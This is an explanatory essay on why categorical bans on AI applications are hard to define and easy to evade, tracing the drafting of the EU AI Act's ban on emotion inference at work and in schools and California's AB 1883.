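# Why bans on AI applications are hard to define and easy to evade: the case of emotion recognition at work and in education

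## What does it mean to ban an AI application, and what do the emotion-recognition bans forbid?

Emotion recognition is the use of AI to identify or infer what a person feels, usually from the face, voice or body. Two jurisdictions forbid it in settings where people can seldom refuse. The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in every sector of the economy, has banned inferring emotions in workplaces and education institutions since 2 February 2025. California's Assembly Bill 1883 stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to read their workers' emotional states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law names no starting date, but such bills usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 1 January 2027, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026),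 a bill tracker's page that reprints the final text.

Both laws are categorical prohibitions: rules that forbid a defined kind of AI application outright, whatever safeguards its maker or user adopts. Lawmakers more often regulate a risky product by setting conditions. If a car fails a required crash test, for example, the carmaker can strengthen the frame, test it again and sell it if it passes. Under a categorical prohibition, a forbidden product stays illegal even with more accurate software, a consent form or a manager who double-checks each result. The ban depends only on whether the product belongs to the forbidden kind, so the few words that define that kind are very important.

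### The AI Act's four tiers

The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe. The Guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act's bans, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Emotion recognition is a good example because closely related products fall into different tiers.

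| Tier | What the Act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Forbids the practice (Article 5) | A call centre tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice analysis |
| High risk | Allows the system, subject to duties | The same call centre tracks its customers' anger through voice analysis |
| Transparency risk | Requires disclosure (Article 50) | A chatbot; also the customer system above, which owes disclosure on top of its high-risk duties |
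| Minimal or no risk | Imposes no duties | A program judges the tone of a magazine article from its text |

A company can carry out the duties in the high-risk tier well or badly. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that supplies a high-risk system must run a risk management process, keep logs, manage the quality of its data, provide for human oversight, register the system in an EU database and write instructions for its customers. When the Act was proposed, one estimate was that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations under it.

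Article 5 lists the practices that the Act bans outright. There were eight when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later added AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

An emotion recognition system that falls outside the ban on emotion inference because one of the ban's conditions is missing counts as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A company that avoids the ban is therefore still meant to meet the full set of high-risk duties. The ban has applied since February 2025 and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026, but the duties for Annex III systems begin only on 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act itself requires little beyond disclosure for a workplace system outside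 the ban, though data protection and employment law still bind the employer who runs it.

### Who the rules bind, and when

The Act divides responsibility between two main roles, both defined in full in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

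Suppose a Canadian software firm writes a program that reads emotions from webcam video, and a call centre in Rotterdam buys it. The Canadian firm is the provider, and the Act applies to it because it sells the program in the EU. The call centre is the deployer. The team leader who watches the dashboard is not a deployer, because she acts for the call centre and under its control. If the call centre had written the program for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

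The ban on emotion inference covers three acts, which happen at different moments:

- Placing on the market is the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of business. It makes no difference whether the customer pays, or whether the software arrives as a download, inside a device or through a cloud service.
- Putting into service is the supply of a system straight to a deployer for its first use, or an organisation's first use of a system that it built for itself.
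- The Act does not define use. The Commission takes it to cover any moment in the system's life after those first steps, and to include misuse that the provider could not have foreseen.

The intended purpose of a system is the use that its provider states in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. Because the provider writes these documents, it has some control over its own legal position. If the Canadian firm markets its program for testing film audiences, and its terms of use exclude workplaces, those facts count when an authority determines what the firm put on the market. They do not protect the call centre. The Commission states explicitly in the Guidelines that an employer who uses a system to infer emotions at work breaks the ban even if the contract with the supplier ruled out that use.

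### What the products take in and put out

Emotion-recognition products differ mainly in the data they use. Many analyze faces recorded by a webcam or ceiling camera. Others analyze voices from phone or video calls. Some measure how a person types, walks, sits or moves their eyes, and a smaller group measures body signals such as heartbeat or electrical activity in the brain. A California Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1883 also lists body temperature and sweat among the things employers can track. Other products analyze written text, such as emails and chat messages, for signs of anger or satisfaction.

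The EU definition covers only inference from biometric data, which the AI Act defines as personal data obtained through technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data from faces, voices and typing rhythm but, on the Commission's reading, not the content of a written message.

The software then turns the recording into measurements and links these to a feeling. According to the Commission, a system can do this by comparing what it records with an emotion that its makers programmed in, or by applying a model that has learned from data which patterns tend to go with which emotions. The result may be a label such as "angry" or "sad", or a score for something like boredom, interest or stress, and it may describe one person or the mood of a team on a video call. Some products only measure, such as a device that counts how often a newsreader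 smiles at the camera. Inference begins when a system concludes that she is happy.

Some employers buy emotion-recognition tools to check whether staff are paying attention. The California Assembly analysis gives this as the purpose of webcam tools that track faces and body movements. The Guidelines mention recruitment, monitoring boredom, and wellbeing applications that promise happier workers. A company with hybrid teams might want early warning of a conflict. Schools and universities want to know whether pupils are engaged in a lesson, how anxious a student seems in an online exam, or how a candidate comes across in an admissions test. A few uses plainly serve the individual employee, such as software that helps an autistic person understand colleagues' feelings.

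Companies also sell much the same technology for advertising, entertainment, health care and policing. The Commission uses the term "dual use" for systems that serve both a civilian purpose and a military or national security one. More broadly, the term fits any technology that can serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose, as emotion recognition can. A call centre that bought voice analysis to help its agents deal with angry callers already has most of what it would need to score the agents' emotions.

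### The text of the two bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI that serves to "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except where the system is intended for use "for medical or safety reasons". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the provision in its annotated edition, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The Act's preamble bases the ban on doubt that the technology works reliably and on the weak position of workers and students relative to those who would use it on them.

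The Commission breaks the provision down into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions. (The Commission takes this to include merely identifying them, and to require biometric data.)
3. The inference concerns people in a workplace or an education institution.
4. No medical or safety reason exempts the system.

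The ban applies only where all of the conditions hold at once. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists three conditions in its guide *Prohibited practices* and treats the exemption separately, but the result is the same.

Since every condition has to hold, changing one is enough to take a system out of the ban. A call centre that scores its agents' voices for anger meets all four. If it analyses its customers' voices instead, the people observed are no longer workers, and the system moves to the high-risk tier, even though the same software can be used on the other audio channel. If the call centre analyses its agents' chat messages instead of their voices, it no longer uses biometric data. And if an agent with autism uses emotion recognition as an aid in dealing with colleagues, the medical exemption can cover it. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy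 Forum, a privacy think tank, observes that all the Act's prohibitions have this cumulative structure, which narrows them to very specific uses.

California's AB 1883 forbids public and private employers from using workplace surveillance tools on their employees if the tools use AI to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system's activity. It places no duty on the companies that make such tools, and it does not stop employers from using surveillance tools to ensure safety.

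### Rules that catch too much and too little

Any rule that forbids a class of things will fit its purpose imperfectly. Suppose a swimming pool forbids glass bottles at the poolside because broken glass cuts bare feet. The rule is over-inclusive, because it forbids harmless things such as a toughened glass bottle in a padded sleeve, and under-inclusive, because it allows harmful things such as a china mug. The manager could instead forbid "anything that can break into sharp pieces". That would cover the mug, but it would also cover sunglasses and phones, and lifeguards would have to decide whether each object people brought in could break that way.

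Over-inclusion and under-inclusion do more harm in a ban than in a set of conditions. An over-inclusive conditional rule puts a harmless product through unnecessary tests, while an over-inclusive ban prohibits it altogether. Drafters therefore have good reason to define a ban's target narrowly and attach exemptions, and those who interpret the ban have reason to be cautious. The Commission asks for a narrow reading of the Article 5 bans because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. This caution leads to under-inclusion. An exemption that permits the autistic employee's aid also gives other users wording they can invoke, and a definition limited to biometric data does not cover software that scans staff emails for anger.

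A ban can fail because of its definition, its exemptions or its enforcement. The definition fails when a product does what lawmakers were worried about but falls outside the wording of the law. A vendor may have redesigned the product to avoid the ban or relabelled it, which means describing the same function in terms the law does not use, or the wording may never have covered the product.

A ban can also fail at its exemption, when a product meets the definition but its user claims a permitted reason. That reason may be weak, or it may be true at first but not later. For example, an employer might measure stress among people who handle dangerous chemicals, which the Commission accepts where stress would create a specific danger, and then use the same data in annual appraisals, which it does not accept.

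Enforcement fails when a system meets every condition of the ban and no exception applies, but nobody with the power to stop it finds out or acts. In the EU, national authorities have that power, and they can open a case themselves or respond to a complaint. A worker is unlikely to complain if she does not know that software is scoring her voice.

"Evasion" can refer to both legal and illegal conduct. A vendor who redesigns a product so that it falls outside the definition has obeyed the law, even if lawmakers dislike the result, while an employer who secretly runs a forbidden system has broken it. When an exemption might apply, outsiders often can't easily tell whether the use is legal, because that depends on why the employer switched the system on and what it did with the results.

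## How did the European ban and its medical and safety exemptions come to be written?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each amend the draft. Their negotiators then meet in closed sessions called trilogues, with the Commission present, until they agree on one text. For the AI Act, the process from draft to agreement lasted from April 2021 to December 2023. The Commission's draft had no ban on inferring emotions. Parliament added one in June 2023, and the medical and safety exemption came from the Council's side that autumn.

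### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal defined an emotion recognition system as one that uses people's biometric data to identify or infer what they feel or intend. The definition appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 24 November that sets the institutions' versions of the Act side by side.

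The proposal used this definition mainly for a disclosure duty, which required anyone using such a system on people to tell them. The Commission also listed the detection of emotional states as high-risk, but only for police forces and for migration and border authorities, in the same entries as "polygraphs and similar tools". *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning's article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, later reproduced those entries from a negotiating document.

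The proposal would have required an employer who scored workers' faces for anger to notify them. If the employer also used the scores to evaluate performance, a separate high-risk entry on employment would have applied, but the proposal would not have banned the practice in either case.

### The call for a ban

Two months later the EU's data protection bodies asked for much more. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2021) called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked lawmakers to ban it, with narrow exceptions for health and research. SCL's *EDPB & EDPS want ban on automated recognition of human features*, a summary for technology lawyers, mentions patients for whom emotion recognition is important.

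The opinion was not binding, and lawmakers eventually chose a quite different design. The proposed ban would have covered every setting, including shops and police stations as well as offices, unless an exception applied. There was no exception for safety, so an employer could not lawfully have monitored crane operators for signs of panic to prevent accidents.

Rights groups were already campaigning for "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no safeguard could make acceptable. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, welcomed the joint opinion in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*, but complained that the Commission had classed many of the most harmful uses merely as high-risk, with "disappointingly weak safeguards". Access Now wrote in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* that it and its allies had called for a full ban on emotion recognition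 throughout the negotiations.

Labour organisations asked for a narrower ban. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, wanted to ban emotion recognition at work. It also wanted workplace AI to respect labour law and employee representatives' right to share in decisions. Critics in both camps could cite doubts about the technology and concerns about workers' weak position. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that both later appeared in the Act's preamble.

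### Parliament's four settings

On 6 December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, unanimously adopted its general approach, the version it would defend in negotiations. It contained no ban on emotion recognition. The Council added "psychological states" to the Commission's definition, which already covered emotions and intentions. According to Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*, it also added a provision on informing people about emotion recognition, but exempted law enforcement authorities from the duty to inform.

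Parliament confirmed its own version on 14 June 2023. It prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education institutions. EUbusiness published a reaction praising the members for choosing "freedom and democracy over biometric surveillance dystopia".

Parliament's emotion ban had no exemptions, which is odd because Parliament wrote a therapeutic exemption into two neighbouring bans, on subliminal manipulation and on sorting people into sensitive categories from their biometric data. Both exemptions required an approved therapeutic purpose and the specific informed consent of the people concerned. It is unclear whether Parliament omitted a similar exemption from the emotion ban deliberately or by oversight. Taken literally, the ban would have outlawed a stress monitor that a hospital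 offered to its own nurses as part of their treatment.

Parliament also widened the definition of an emotion recognition system to include "thoughts" and "states of mind" and to cover groups as well as individuals. It added "biometric-based data", meaning data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural signals, alongside biometric data.

By November 2023 the negotiators had settled on the Commission's 2021 wording, dropping Parliament's references to thoughts and states of mind and the Council's reference to psychological states. Either institution's broader wording would easily have covered concentration, boredom or stress, but under the Commission's wording a company can argue that these are not emotions.

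The final Act did keep Parliament's phrase "to infer emotions" in the ban, instead of the defined term "emotion recognition system". The Commission had written that term's definition in 2021 for a disclosure duty, and Parliament wrote the ban separately in 2023. The definition covers identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, but only from biometric data. The ban mentions only inferring emotions and does not specify a type of data. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes from this mismatch that the definition can serve as a reference point for the ban but is not equivalent to it. The Commission later had to connect the two in its Guidelines.

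### Industry's objections

Technology companies objected within weeks. In July 2023, CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications firms, published *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act*. It called the intention to protect workers commendable but warned that the broad wording could do the opposite. For example, it thought Parliament's definition of emotion recognition would entirely ban systems that sound an alarm when a car driver dozes off. It proposed either excluding AI that serves "physical and non-physical safety" or moving specific harmful uses to the high-risk list.

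The phrase "non-physical safety" would have made the exemption very wide, because a manager could describe almost any monitoring of workers' moods as protecting them from conflict or distress.

A second association, DIGITALEUROPE, made its case in *AI Act trilogues* (2023) on 16 October 2023. It called Parliament's ban "overly broad" and described "myriad useful, sometimes lifesaving applications", listing systems that monitor the fatigue or vital signs of pilots and drivers, identify aggression on public transport, and support emergency call handlers. Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues* reported the argument that month and added train operators to the list.

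DIGITALEUROPE liked the therapeutic exemption that Parliament had put in the other bans but found it too narrow. It wanted the AI Act to recognise all the medical purposes covered by EU law on medical devices, including diagnosis, prevention, monitoring and prognosis.

The safety examples are weak arguments for exempting emotion recognition. Fatigue and vital signs are bodily states, not emotions. Aggressive passengers and emergency callers do show emotions, but they are usually neither workers nor pupils, so a ban confined to workplaces and schools would not cover them. Neither association gave an example in which someone had to infer a worker's anger, fear or sadness to prevent an accident. The example of the dozing driver does show a problem with Parliament's definition, since drowsiness could count as a "state of mind", but narrowing the definition would have solved it without a safety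 exemption.

### Two options in October 2023

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the governments. It set out its compromise ideas in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October with the same title as the November one. Spain generally planned to accept only some of Parliament's new bans and to treat the uses covered by the rest as high-risk. It offered two solutions for emotion recognition.

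The first kept all four of Parliament's settings but limited the ban to specific uses. It required at least a definition aimed at individuals, so that screening crowds would stay legal. It also required exemptions for "possibly beneficial use cases" and for "authorised medical and safety reasons", such as spotting fatigue or drowsiness that could cause an accident. This is the earliest wording of the exemption in the Council's notes.

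The second solution limited the ban to workplaces and education institutions and left emotion recognition by police and border authorities in the high-risk tier. The Presidency did not attach a list of exemptions.

The options on paper were a ban in four settings with exemptions or a ban in two settings. In its compromise text of 24 November, the Presidency combined the concessions. It accepted a ban "only at the workplace and in educational institutions" and also exempted systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The second option in the October note arguably included some exemptions too, since the note also described a limited ban on specific use cases. Even so, the Presidency's draft was narrower on both counts than the ban Parliament had asked for, which covered four settings with no exemption.

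The Presidency gave little reason for dropping police and borders from the ban. In the October note it defended biometric categorisation and predictive policing as important tools for law enforcement, but for emotion recognition it only referred to the Council's existing position. In November it cited the "very limited flexibilities" of the member states. Access Now also blames pressure from member states.

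This almost reversed the Commission's original view of the risks. In 2021 the Commission had singled out police and migration authorities as the users whose emotion detection needed strict rules, while employers and schools would have had to do little more than give notice. By late 2023 the plan was to ban its use by employers and schools outright, but not by police and migration authorities.

### Who asked for the exemption?

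The Council Presidency consulted the governments between 4 and 12 October 2023, partly in a working party and partly informally, and then wrote that it had addressed all their concerns. The Council's notes do not record who, if anyone, asked for a medical or safety exemption.

DIGITALEUROPE published its paper on 16 October, after the consultation had ended and one day before the Presidency's note, so the paper itself can hardly have prompted the wording, though the association may have made the same points earlier in private. CCIA Europe's paper came out three months before the note, and its request to exclude safety uses, with drowsiness as the example, is close to what the Presidency proposed. The safety half of the exemption probably came from this argument, whether companies made it to the Presidency directly or through national governments.

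The medical exemption has older and more varied sources than the safety one. The data protection bodies had asked for a health exception in 2021, and Parliament had already exempted therapeutic uses from other bans. A medical exemption would probably have been uncontroversial, though the November draft left out the informed consent requirement that Parliament had included elsewhere.

Similar wording and convenient dates do not prove influence. The exemption also took shape mostly out of public view. The Council marked both notes LIMITE, a label that keeps documents out of general circulation.

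### The December deal

The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and lasted more than 30 hours. Prohibitions and exceptions for the security services were among the hardest subjects. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had earlier called the Council's wish for law enforcement exemptions a major obstacle to agreement. But during the talks he supported the Council's demands at least for a time, according to a Euractiv report that Henning cites. Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain, did too. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator, opposed them, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

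Those demands concerned the whole package of bans, and the reports do not show how much time, if any, the negotiators spent on the words "medical or safety reasons". Henning published the text that the Council presented during the session. Its exemption matches the November draft word for word, so the negotiators had probably not argued much over the phrase.

The Council's text did contain a change that would have mattered to vendors. It prohibited only "the use of AI systems to infer emotions", whereas Parliament's ban and the November draft had also covered placing such systems on the market and putting them into service. Under the Council's version, a software company could have sold an emotion-scoring program to employers, and only the employers who used it would have breached the ban. The adopted Act covers all three activities, so the negotiators must have restored the other two.

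They added a qualification, however. The ban covers putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose". Parliament's text had no such words.

Not all public accounts of the deal mentioned the exemption. The European Parliament's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the banned applications without mentioning an exemption. Access Now reported that the deal "apparently" allowed medical and safety exceptions, and called them "a gaping loophole". *The AI Act*, an article in the magazine Social Europe, raised the question of where safety begins and ends in a workplace. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, told Henning that member states seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable.

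The deal also gave the bans the shortest lead time in the Act, six months, compared with 24 for most other provisions. It set the maximum fine for breaching them at €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, rather than the 6.5% the Council had wanted.

### What moved into the recitals

In January 2024 officials revised the Act's recitals to fit the articles negotiators had agreed. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble, where lawmakers explain their reasons and often what they meant by a term. The revised recitals appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January. Two of them matter for emotion recognition. In the adopted Act, recital 18 elaborates on the definition and recital 44 explains the ban.

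The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to a law, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Courts and regulators still use recitals to choose between plausible readings of an article, but a recital cannot add a condition that the article's wording rules out.

The exemption changed as it moved between these documents:

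| Text | Exempted purposes | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency's first option, 17 October 2023 | "authorised medical and safety reasons", and "possibly beneficial use cases" | Safety-related fatigue and drowsiness |
| Presidency's draft, 24 November 2023 | "medical or safety reasons" | None |
| Council's text at the December trilogue | "medical or safety reasons" | None |
| Article 5(1)(f) as adopted | "medical or safety reasons" | None |
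| Recital 44 as adopted | "strictly for medical or safety reasons" | Therapeutic systems |

The word "authorised" disappeared between October and November. The Presidency never explained who would give the authorisation, and the word may only have meant uses that other laws permit. Still, if it had stayed, an employer would at least have had to point to some authorisation. Under the adopted text, the employer decides whether its reasons are medical or safety-related, and any check by an authority comes afterwards.

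The examples of fatigue and drowsiness went into Recital 18 instead. The recital lists eleven emotions and intentions, among them happiness, anger, shame and contempt, and excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. It specifically excludes systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions.

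Suppose a haulage firm installs cameras that spot drowsy drivers. Under the October plan, the cameras would have counted as emotion recognition but escaped the ban through the safety exemption its industry had asked for. Under the Act as adopted, that exemption would leave them in the high-risk tier. Recital 18 instead excludes them from emotion recognition, which is better for the firm because it owes neither the high-risk duties nor the disclosure that come with emotion recognition.

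The safety exemption stayed in the law but lost its only concrete example. Systems that detect drowsy drivers no longer need it, and the one example in Recital 44 is medical. Lawmakers therefore left others to work out which inferences about real emotions a safety reason could justify. The Commission has since answered narrowly in its Guidelines.

The word "strictly" appears in Recital 44 but not in Article 5, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A vendor might advertise a stress monitor to chemical plants both for preventing accidents and for finding out which shifts work best. The monitor would not qualify for the exemption if its use had to be strictly for medical or safety reasons. An employer relying on Article 5 alone could argue that safety was one of its reasons and that the article does not require it to be the only one. A court would probably follow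 the recital, because "strictly" fits the article's wording and judges tend to read exceptions narrowly. Still, the employer's argument would be harder to make if the drafters had put the word in the article.

In other respects Recital 44 is looser than the article. It concerns systems that "detect the emotional state" of people in "situations related to the workplace and education". The first phrase comes from the Commission's 2021 entries on police and migration. The second could cover situations outside the workplace or school, such as a video job interview taken from home. A regulator who wants a broad ban and a company that wants a narrow one can therefore both cite the preamble.

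### The 2026 amendment

The EU reopened Article 5 in 2026 to add new bans on sexual imagery, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. In a note of 17 April, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that the co-legislators had agreed to frame these bans narrowly to avoid catching harmless systems. The industry's main complaint about Parliament's emotion ban in 2023 was also that it would catch harmless systems. The Council gave its final approval in July (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The wording of Article 5(1)(f), including its medical and safety exemption, appears unchanged.

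The amendment did delay the other half of the 2023 bargain. Parliament had given up a ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities, and in return the Council had agreed to classify those uses as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems now apply to them only from 2 December 2027, almost three years after the ban on emotion recognition by employers and schools took effect.

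## How did California write its ban, and what did it drop on the way?

California's ban on emotion inference is what remained after legislators cut most of a broader bill, whereas EU legislators added their ban to a draft that had none. Isaac Bryan, a Democratic Assembly member from Los Angeles, introduced the California bill, AB 1883, on 12 February 2026 to restrict many kinds of workplace surveillance. The Assembly passed it on 27 May by 52 votes to 12, and the Senate passed a much shorter version on 28 August by 28 to 9. Two days later the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 56 to 8.

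The governor signed the bill on 30 September, and it became Chapter 853 of the year's statutes. The final text, which GovBuddy reprints, adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code and should apply from 1 January 2027.

### The bills of 2025

Bryan had tried before with AB 1221 of 2025, which would have prohibited surveillance tools that incorporate facial, gait or emotion recognition. According to the text on LegiPlex, it would also have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before introducing a surveillance tool, describing the data and the tool's purpose. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost, never released it for a floor vote.

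A second bill, SB 7, would have required notice whenever employers used automated systems to make decisions about workers. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and did not address misuse directly. A third bill, AB 1331, stalled in the Senate until 2026. Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 1883, and it now generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

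Bryan left the notice duty out of his 2026 bill and kept the outright prohibitions, probably because of the veto, though the committee analyses do not confirm this. In the same session, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held back AB 1898, a separate bill that would have required notice of workplace AI tools. The ban passed and the disclosure duty did not, even though bans are usually harsher. This may be because a notice duty affects every employer with a security camera, while a ban on reading emotions affects only the few who do it.

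### Four versions

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, publishes every version of AB 1883 with the committee analyses. The main changes were these:

| Subject | 12 March | 13 April | 18 May | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | No tools containing "emotion recognition technology", defined as AI that analyses biometric data | No tool may make inferences about emotional state | As in April | No AI tool for recognising, inferring or predicting emotional state |
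| Neural data | No tools that collect it | No tool may collect it | As in April | No AI tool for collecting it |
| Gait | No gait recognition | No inferences from gait | As in April | Dropped |
| Facial recognition | Only to unlock devices or secure areas | As in March | No inferences for firing, deactivation or discipline | Dropped |
| Legally protected activity, such as union organising | No identifying, profiling or inferring | No inferring | As in April | Dropped |
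| Protected status, such as race or disability | No inferring | As in March | As in March | Dropped |
| Safety uses | Not mentioned | Allowed if the tool's AI makes no inferences from emotional or other listed data | As in April, with facial data off the list | Allowed, without that condition |
| Federal defence and aerospace work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Exempt | Exempt |
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | As in March | As in March | Employees only |

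The March version banned tools based on what they contained. Cities and counties objected that cameras, key fobs, ID badges, GPS trackers and chat platforms such as Slack collect data about workers passively, and that a court might read the bill as a blanket ban on them. In April, Bryan rewrote it as a list of things an employer may not do with a tool. In its analysis, the Assembly privacy committee described this as a move towards "largely technology neutral language" and thought it answered many of the objections.

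The rewrite also deleted the bill's definition of emotion recognition technology. The March version defined it as AI that analyses a worker's biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, vocal intonation, gait, heart rate and skin conductance, to "infer, predict, or modify" the worker's "internal emotional and behavioral state".

Deleting the definition broadened the ban, since an inference no longer had to come from the body, but also narrowed it by removing "behavioral state" and "modify". One of Bryan's main examples was software from Cogito, now part of Verint, that MetLife and Humana used in call centres. It prompted agents to sound happy and receptive, and told supervisors which agents had received the most prompts. Under the March text, a regulator could have argued that the software was modifying the agents' state. Under the final text, a regulator has to show that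 the software recognises, infers or predicts an emotional state, and the vendor can reply that it only measures tone of voice.

### Who asked for the cuts

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, with the Teamsters as co-sponsor. Dozens of other unions and several privacy groups supported it. The unions argued that the tools could misread people from other cultures and label their speech "aggressive". Two coalitions opposed the bill, one of businesses, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, and one of public employers.

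Business groups objected to the clause on protected activity, saying that a security camera cannot turn itself off during a strike and that company servers store whatever employees write about a union. They objected to the clause on protected status by pointing to staff surveys in which people volunteer their religion or veteran status. They also wanted to use gait analysis to organise warehouses and facial recognition to find out who is in a building during an emergency.

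The May version narrowed the facial recognition clause. In late June, Bryan agreed to drop everything except emotional states and neural data, which Senate staff said would "dramatically narrow the bill". Staff attributed the change to "concerns raised" about the bill's breadth but did not name the groups that had persuaded him. The business coalition had objected to the emotion clause as well, and wanted to allow tools that detect unsafe driving in vehicles or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers.

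The emotion clause probably survived because few employers rely on inferring emotions, so banning it would disrupt little ordinary business. The other clauses would disrupt more, since almost every employer has a camera that would film a strike, and many have a personnel database that records disabilities.

These cuts removed protection against some of the practices Bryan had cited to justify the bill. He had described Whole Foods mapping which shops were likely to unionise, and Perceptyx, a survey company, offering a "union vulnerability index". AB 1883 now prohibits such tools only if they use AI to infer an individual's emotional state. Other laws still forbid employers to punish workers for organising or to discriminate against them, but they were already in force when Bryan wrote the bill.

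In August, the business coalition got two more changes it wanted. Legislators removed independent contractors from the bill, as it had asked. The coalition had also opposed letting workers sue, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that Bryan struck that right in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Public employers had made similar complaints about lawsuits. Despite these changes, most of the opponents were still on the Senate's opposition list on 24 August.

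Job applicants also seem to fall outside the final text, since it defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer". The Senate labour committee's analysis cited HireVue's hiring software, which scored applicants' tone of voice in video interviews, as an example of AI-powered monitoring, but an employer could still use such software on applicants without breaching AB 1883.

Some official documents were never updated to reflect the cuts. A Senate analysis of 24 August quotes Bryan as still promising that the bill will stop employers inferring immigration status and the likelihood of unionising, though legislators had removed those clauses seven weeks earlier. California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so these errors could mislead judges as well as newspaper readers.

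### From "capable of" to "for"

The July version prohibited any AI surveillance tool that "is capable of" recognising or inferring emotional states. The Senate changed this on 21 August, and the final text prohibits using such a tool "for" those purposes. The Senate's analysis described the day's amendments as applying the bill to employees, revising definitions and making "technical and conforming changes", without mentioning the new wording. The Assembly's summary for its final vote on 30 August still used "capable of".

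The change matters for dual-use products. In April, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee had warned that an employer could face enforcement for a security camera with AI that detects a person's unease. Under the July wording, owning and using that camera would have been illegal even with the detector switched off. Under the final wording, the employer can keep the camera if the detector stays off.

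The phrase "capable of" covered too many products, and the problem grew as ordinary software gained the ability to judge moods. But that wording was much easier to check, because an inspector could have read the product's specification, but now has to find out what the employer used the product for. The legislative record does not show who asked for the change.

The new sentence is also ambiguous. It forbids an employer to "use a workplace surveillance tool that uses artificial intelligence on employees for" the listed purposes, and "for" could describe either the employer's use of the tool or the tool's use of AI. Suppose a call centre buys monitoring software to measure how long calls last, and the software also scores every agent for frustration. A manager who ignores the scores has a defence under the first reading but not under the second. The second reading fits the grammar slightly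 better, because "for" is closer to "uses artificial intelligence", and it would make the ban harder to evade.

The phrase "an individual's emotional state" is also ambiguous. The tool has to use AI on employees, but the law does not expressly require that the individual be an employee. The ban might therefore cover a monitoring tool that records both sides of a call and scores only the customer's anger. A court could well reject that reading, since the law is about protecting employees.

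### Typed messages and brain signals

The law defines a workplace surveillance tool as any device or software that gathers, or helps to gather, information about employees, including their "communications", "biometrics" and "behaviors". A supervisor who simply watches the staff is not using one. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg calls the bill's definitions broad. This definition would cover a webcam, a time-tracking program and a company's chat platform.

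The ban therefore appears to cover typed messages. If an employer runs AI over its staff's emails to find out who is angry, the software collects communications and infers an emotional state. The final text does not require biometric data, and the Legislature deleted the one definition that had required it. An employer might argue for a narrower reading because Bryan and the unions consistently described emotion recognition in terms of faces, voices and heart rates, but the enacted text is broader than their examples. In Europe, the same employer could avoid the EU ban by analysing text instead of voices.

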